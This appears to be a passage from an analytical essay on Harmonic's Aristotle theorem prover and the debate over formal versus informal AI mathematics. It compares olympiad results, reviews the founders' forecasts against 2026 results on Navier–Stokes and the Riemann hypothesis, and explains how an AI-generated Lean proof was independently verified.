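3. It translated the lemma statements into Lean and corrected any that produced errors.
4. The search tried to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem remained unproved, Aristotle kept the proved lemmas, proposed new ones and tried again.

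This is close to the more efficient method in the example with four lemmas, with a language model supplying the plan. On the fourth IMO problem, an informal draft confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle fixed the error while turning the draft into Lean, but kept the main idea.

A separate program, Yuclid, handled plane geometry outside Lean. It derives new facts from a diagram by applying rules and solving equations, much like DeepMind's earlier AlphaGeometry. Aristotle also used test-time training, in which Harmonic retrained the model on traces of its own search after a round of failed attempts, then had it try the same problem again. Before the contest, this method had solved difficult problems that the original model couldn't solve with the same amount of search.

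The design looks elaborate for a company that believes in *The Bitter Lesson*. Achim said in February 2026 that Aristotle "now looks quite different", with many parts "consolidated and improved", so the report may not describe the current product well.

### The 2025 olympiad

Aristotle solved five of the six problems, but it relied on human translation and a great deal of computing, neither of which undermines the proofs. People translated the six problem statements into Lean by hand, though Aristotle formalised its own lemmas. When a problem asked for an unknown number, a language model with programming tools first suggested candidate answers, and Aristotle then had to prove one. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel.

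The Chinese company ByteDance also reached gold-medal level with Lean proofs. Its system, Seed-Prover, wrote a whole proof and revised it until Lean accepted it, whereas Aristotle built its proofs one step at a time. Training against a proof checker evidently doesn't require Aristotle's kind of search.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same 35 points with proofs in ordinary language. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the IMO certified DeepMind's result, while OpenAI tested its model outside the competition, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or other tools. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's researchers said the company paid three former medallists to grade each proof, and the graders agreed on every one. The model also replied "No answer" to the sixth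 problem instead of making something up, so a system without a proof checker had learned some of the restraint that Lean imposes on Aristotle.

OpenAI had turned down an invitation to do the contest formally. Willison quotes its researcher Noam Brown as saying that the IMO had invited the company to take part in a Lean version about two months earlier. The team wanted methods for tasks that are hard to verify, because most of the world can't be formalised. Such methods have an advantage if the aim is general reasoning, since Harmonic has to bet that skill in mathematics will carry over to other areas.

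DeepMind's change of method is harder for Achim to explain. Its formal system, AlphaProof, took two to three days to reach silver-medal level in 2024. The Express Tribune reported that in 2025 DeepMind used natural language and finished within the contest's time limit. Tenev guessed that DeepMind had tried AlphaProof again and that "maybe it just didn't do as well". DeepMind's language models had also improved in the meantime, so formal training hadn't necessarily stopped working. Still, DeepMind had found another route to a higher score despite already having a successful formal system.

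Achim replied that Harmonic had expected formal mathematics to make reinforcement learning more efficient, and that this had "proved out", because the company was "punching well above our weight" against much larger laboratories. Matching them was remarkable for a small company, but he gave no computing figures for either side, and headcount is a poor substitute. OpenAI's core team was three people, whose final push took a couple of months, but they relied on a very large company's models and infrastructure. Harmonic also started from a pretrained language model, and a full comparison would have to include the resources used to train it.

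### Formal output and formal training

In 2026 Achim said the debate between formal and informal mathematics was "settled" in favour of formal. He added that the most efficient way to train a model was still debatable, and that some aspects of informal reasoning were helpful. So the claim he considers settled is that AI will output its mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A model can do this without having learned its mathematics from a proof checker.

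The evidence since then mostly favours Achim on output. When a general-purpose model produced the Riemann proof in November, others could certify it because it was released in Lean. But when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, only 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Achim would probably take those repairs as an argument for more certificates.

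General-purpose models have caught up with most specialised provers, and olympiad scores no longer separate the two groups. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that an investor gave the 2026 olympiad problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the specialist company Axiom Math, and that all four got full marks.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison. They gave general-purpose models a Lean file to edit, showed them Lean's errors after every edit, and sent finished attempts to a checker. After a rejection, the model summarised what had worked and what had failed, then tried again until it found a proof or the budget ran out. The researchers did not tell the models to plan, split the problem into lemmas or search a tree. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six of the 2026 IMO problems in Lean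 this way, for about $8 each. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

Their most useful test for Achim's case involves AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that combines a general-purpose model with AlphaProof and other components. On five open Erdős problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both systems, the simple loop succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full DeepMind system. Adding a specialised prover and the machinery around it evidently raised the cost on those five problems without improving the success rate. It did help on a sixth problem, where the full system found a proof and all 16 attempts by the simple loop ended with Lean running out of time.

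Lean was still essential to the simple loop, and how a model used it made a large difference. On 100 advanced algebra problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in the company's ordinary coding tool, 73 when Moalla and colleagues replaced that tool's own functions with their Lean tools, and 83 in their full loop. Achim's loop of agents and Lean therefore works very well even when it runs only while a model is solving a problem and doesn't change the model's weights.

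These results count against elaborate systems built around a model more than against training with a proof checker. Aristotle isn't in the main comparisons, and Achim says that Harmonic has already consolidated its own system. Moalla and colleagues also point out that most frontier models are black boxes. Some may well have been trained to write Lean proofs, in which case part of their success would be evidence for Achim's method, though not for needing a specialist company to apply it. A direct test would train two copies of one model with equal computing power, using Lean to reward one and graders of ordinary-language proofs to reward the other. Achim cited no such test when he said that the efficiency of formal training had been demonstrated.

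## Forecasts for mathematics and science, and what has happened since

Achim rarely put dates on his predictions. In the quick-fire round at the end of Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast, the hosts asked when Harmonic would win the IMO. He said "soon", Pat Grady suggested 2025, and he said "soon" again. The hosts then asked about the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Achim asked whether they meant an easy one or a hard one, and Tenev gave the years instead.

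These are the two founders' main forecasts from that episode and from The Cognitive Revolution in February 2026.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achim | September 2024 | Harmonic wins the IMO "soon" | Gold-medal level in 2025 |
| Tenev | September 2024 | Harmonic wins the IMO, "maybe 2024" | A year late |
| Tenev | September 2024 | Navier–Stokes "might be 2026" | OpenAI solved it in September 2026 |
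| Tenev | September 2024 | A Millennium Prize problem in 2028 with human help, or 2029 without | September 2026, with people directing AI agents |
| Tenev | September 2024 | Riemann hypothesis in 2029 | Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 |
| Achim | September 2024 | AI "clearly will get there" on such problems | Right so far, with no date to test |
| Tenev | February 2026 | AI proofs of 5,000 pages in about five years | More than 250,000 pages nine months later |
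| Achim | February 2026 | "Theoretical explanations for everything, basically" by 2030 | Open |

Tenev was a year too optimistic about the IMO, right about Navier–Stokes and three years too cautious about the Riemann hypothesis. The 2024 IMO was over by the time the episode came out, so he presumably recorded his answer earlier. Achim's forecasts are harder to judge because he gave no dates, so they can't be proved wrong. Both men were more confident than the forecasters on Metaculus. According to Tenev, those forecasters gave a 43% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem or contribute significantly to its solution, which he thought was too low.

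In 2024, Achim's best case was that Harmonic would build a tool that many mathematicians would use to solve all the Millennium problems. Two of the problems were solved in 2026, neither by Harmonic.

### Erdős problems and the missing spark

In February 2026 the results were much more modest. Achim said Aristotle's users had begun to solve Erdős problems that had been open for thirty or forty years. Labenz had seen people do this with Aristotle alone. He had also seen a growing number use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to come up with a proof in ordinary language, then Aristotle to formalise and check it.

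That these problems were open for thirty or forty years may also make them sound harder than they were, since an Erdős problem can stay open for decades because hardly anyone has tried it. Achim ranked conjectures by how much effort people put into them. Some are technically open but nobody cares about them, some attract perhaps a hundred mathematicians who each try once or twice a year, and a few are worth years of work.

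Achim found the progress in formalization more striking. A few years earlier, he said, mathematicians would have laughed at the idea of turning a number theory paper into Lean automatically. Now users were uploading whole papers and running Aristotle several times until they had a formal version.

He was more reserved about the models' originality. He hadn't yet seen "the spark of superintelligence", by which he meant a breakthrough idea that people find incomprehensible. He thought the models were combining existing mathematical techniques, sometimes from subfields that nobody had brought together before.

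### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that it develops a singularity in a finite time.

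On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a written proof and a Lean version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at the company had directed 10,000 autonomous agents running on a model that the public can't use. Because people directed agents that worked autonomously, it is hard to say whether Tenev's date for AI with human help or his date for AI alone should apply, but the result came before both dates.

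The outside force caused some argument. The Clay Institute's official description sets the force to zero for a proof that flows stay smooth but allows a smooth force in a proof that they blow up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, presents this as a loophole that OpenAI left open and writes that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem.

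Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were two of the people closest to that version. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao had written about their blow-up results for several related equations, all with a force, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). Alpöge and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of scooping them. On 20 November they posted a 79-page proof, made with heavy use of AI, of blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with no force.

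*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the method, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean formalization, though Faisal reported a day later that the key numerical calculation had not been released. OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Institute posed it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger theorem ten weeks later.

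Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. Blow-up is still a theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof of it. But anyone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true is reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that number could be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

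In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, although it had found a related new result on the way. Alpöge's successful work with Claude ran from 6 October to 16 November, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, for curves over finite number systems. The method depends on a fact about polynomials. If a polynomial of degree d vanishes m times at each of N points, then:

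N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

A large m therefore tightly limits the number of points. Vanishing several times at one place has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another.

On 20 November he released the proof as a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with no paper. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

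Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof. The first is whether the theorem has been translated faithfully into Lean. The others are whether Lean can compile the files, whether they really establish that theorem and not a different one, and whether the proof gets through only because of a kernel bug.

The formal statement was already in mathlib, and it is short:

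```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The number 1 needs an exception because zeta is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll published their work on this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have written the statement to suit the proof.

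Dozens of people then compiled the archive and got the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Compiling is a weak test by itself, because an author can add an axiom, such as one stating that the hypothesis is true. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran that check and found only Lean's three standard axioms, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others searched the files for `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a gap, and found none.

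An author could also redefine a term so that "RiemannHypothesis" meant something trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement.

The kernel still had to be checked. The volunteers exported the raw proof to a file that can't run code, so nothing malicious in the archive could interfere, and ran Lean's own checker and several independently written ones on it. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have a machine-checked guarantee that, assuming set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

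On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result, though a few of the slowest checks were still running the next morning. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Guardian's report that "experts say the claim checks out". Within the week Rubinstein had run a much shorter version of the proof through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

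### The thought experiment, three years on

In Harmonic's founding thought experiment of 2023, AI would produce an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. A general-purpose model, rather than Harmonic's, did so in three.

Achim was right that formal proof would deal with the mistakes. The day of Alpöge's release offered a comparison, which Torres also reports. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading for months. About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it. Volunteers meanwhile needed about a day to certify 17 million lines of Lean. (The people who found problems in Masullo's draft used AI models to read ordinary mathematical prose, so informal checking has come a long way too.)

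Achim's other expectation has held up less well so far. In February he said that writing mathematics formally "makes it digestible for humans". Alpöge's archive has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Reading them at a minute each would take nearly seven years of eight-hour working days. A reader who finished would know that every step follows but might still not understand why the argument works. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

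Tao listed three AI-assisted results that day, from most to least "digested". A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, was already readable. The Navier–Stokes paper needed more work, and the Riemann proof came last. All three have Lean versions, so the differences in how well people understand them must come from something else, chiefly whether somebody has written a good explanation.

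Lean has helped with understanding in a way that Achim didn't emphasise. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Cutting that much from an ordinary proof would be reckless, but with Lean a computer can confirm after every cut that the theorem still holds. There is still a long way to go, since Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

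Tao's very early impression was that Claude's proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry, which fits Achim's picture of models that combine what mathematicians already know. The theta-lift idea may well be a real breakthrough, but it wouldn't count as the spark Achim had been missing, because his rather odd definition excludes ideas that people can follow. Alpöge could describe the idea in a short note, and people struggle only with the length of the rest of the proof.

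### The work left for mathematicians

In 2024 Achim expected that mathematicians would have huge amounts of computing power and would decide where to direct it and how to interpret the results, including failures to find an answer. By 2026 he was calling them "tastemakers", who choose the problems and judge the techniques while Lean does the checking. Tenev was less sure that people would stay useful in the search itself. He compared mathematics to chess, where people worked with computers for a period, until programs became strong enough that a human partner only made them worse.

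Buckmaster also made a comparison with chess after OpenAI's announcement, writing, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him in *After Math* and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess has been. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alpöge spent weeks steering Claude towards the right setting for the Riemann proof, which a person without his training could hardly have done. But most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

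Interpretation looks like the safer half of the job Achim describes for mathematicians, and the Riemann proof has created plenty of interpretive work. But it isn't clear that mathematicians will get as much from a problem once AI has solved it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Much of the value of such a problem lies in the methods people invent while trying to solve it.

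The founders also expected trust and prestige to change. Tenev imagined "citizen mathematicians" who need no contacts at a leading university, because a Lean certificate is enough to show that their proofs are correct. Achim compared this to open-source software, where anyone can contribute code that passes the tests, and suggested measuring a theorem's importance by how many other results depend on it. That measure suits the Riemann hypothesis, which thousands of published results had already assumed. Institutions still have a role, however. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Clay Institute still listed the problem as active in late November, and its prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

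Achim said Harmonic opened Aristotle to the public so that users could decide, through the problems they submit, whether Navier–Stokes matters more than P versus NP (a Millennium problem about the limits of computation). Harmonic could instead have hired mathematicians to work in secret and announced their successes. Users turned out to care about cryptography, graph theory and parts of number theory, among other things. Tenev contrasted Harmonic's approach with a future in which giant AI laboratories make the discoveries and keep the value, which he called "rather dystopian and less likely".

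The year's two most famous results were closer to the future Tenev thought less likely. OpenAI and Alpöge both used internal models, and people inside AI companies decided which problems to use them on. Individual taste still mattered, since Alpöge pursued a problem he had cared about since he was a student, but few mathematicians who share that taste have access to the same model.

### Explanations for everything by 2030

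Labenz ended the February interview by asking what Harmonic's system would be doing in 2030, once the Millennium problems were solved. Achim predicted "theoretical explanations for everything, basically". He argued that science has been short of people who can reason at the highest level. Once AI removes that bottleneck, he expects anything that scientists can pose mathematically to have a consistent theory, and progress to depend on data again. In his example, there might be five theories that unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, and physicists would have to build new colliders to find out which is right.

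Achim is right that experiments would have to choose. The weak step is the one from consistent theories to explanations, because consistency is cheap. Suppose that three measurements give the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them perfectly, and so does

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the line predicts 3 and the other curve predicts 3 + 6c, which could be anything. There are infinitely many consistent theories of these data, so getting down to five requires some judgement of which are simple or illuminating. Lean can check what follows from each theory, but it can't make that judgement. Achim did say that the theories would also "make sense", but he gave no test for this.

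Labenz had already asked how a system trained on formal mathematics could come up with an idea like Einstein's. Achim replied that Einstein could state his theory rigorously in the language of differential geometry, so Lean could encode it too. This is a good answer to the worry that formal logic is too narrow to express new physics, but it doesn't show that a system trained to find proofs would think of the theory.

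His examples from history don't quite fit his argument that the shortage is in reasoning either. He mentioned the microscope, which led to new theories in biology, and the electron microscope, which did the same for chemistry, but both instruments were new sources of data.

Navier–Stokes is a useful test because it is a mathematical problem about physical equations, and AI has solved it. Before the solution, Tao wrote that an answer either way would be intellectually interesting but "would not radically transform" how people model weather or climate, since engineers and forecasters already know well what their simulations can and can't do. Additional reasoning could matter more in fundamental physics, where another Millennium problem is to find a rigorous foundation for theories that particle physicists already use.

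Quantum gravity, Achim's example, arguably reached the data-limited stage long ago. Physicists have had several candidate approaches for decades, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. They expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at around a million billion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Achim allowed that "we'll have to wait a while to build those colliders", and when Labenz pressed him, he said he was describing where things end up "asymptotically", which is easier to defend than a date of 2030.
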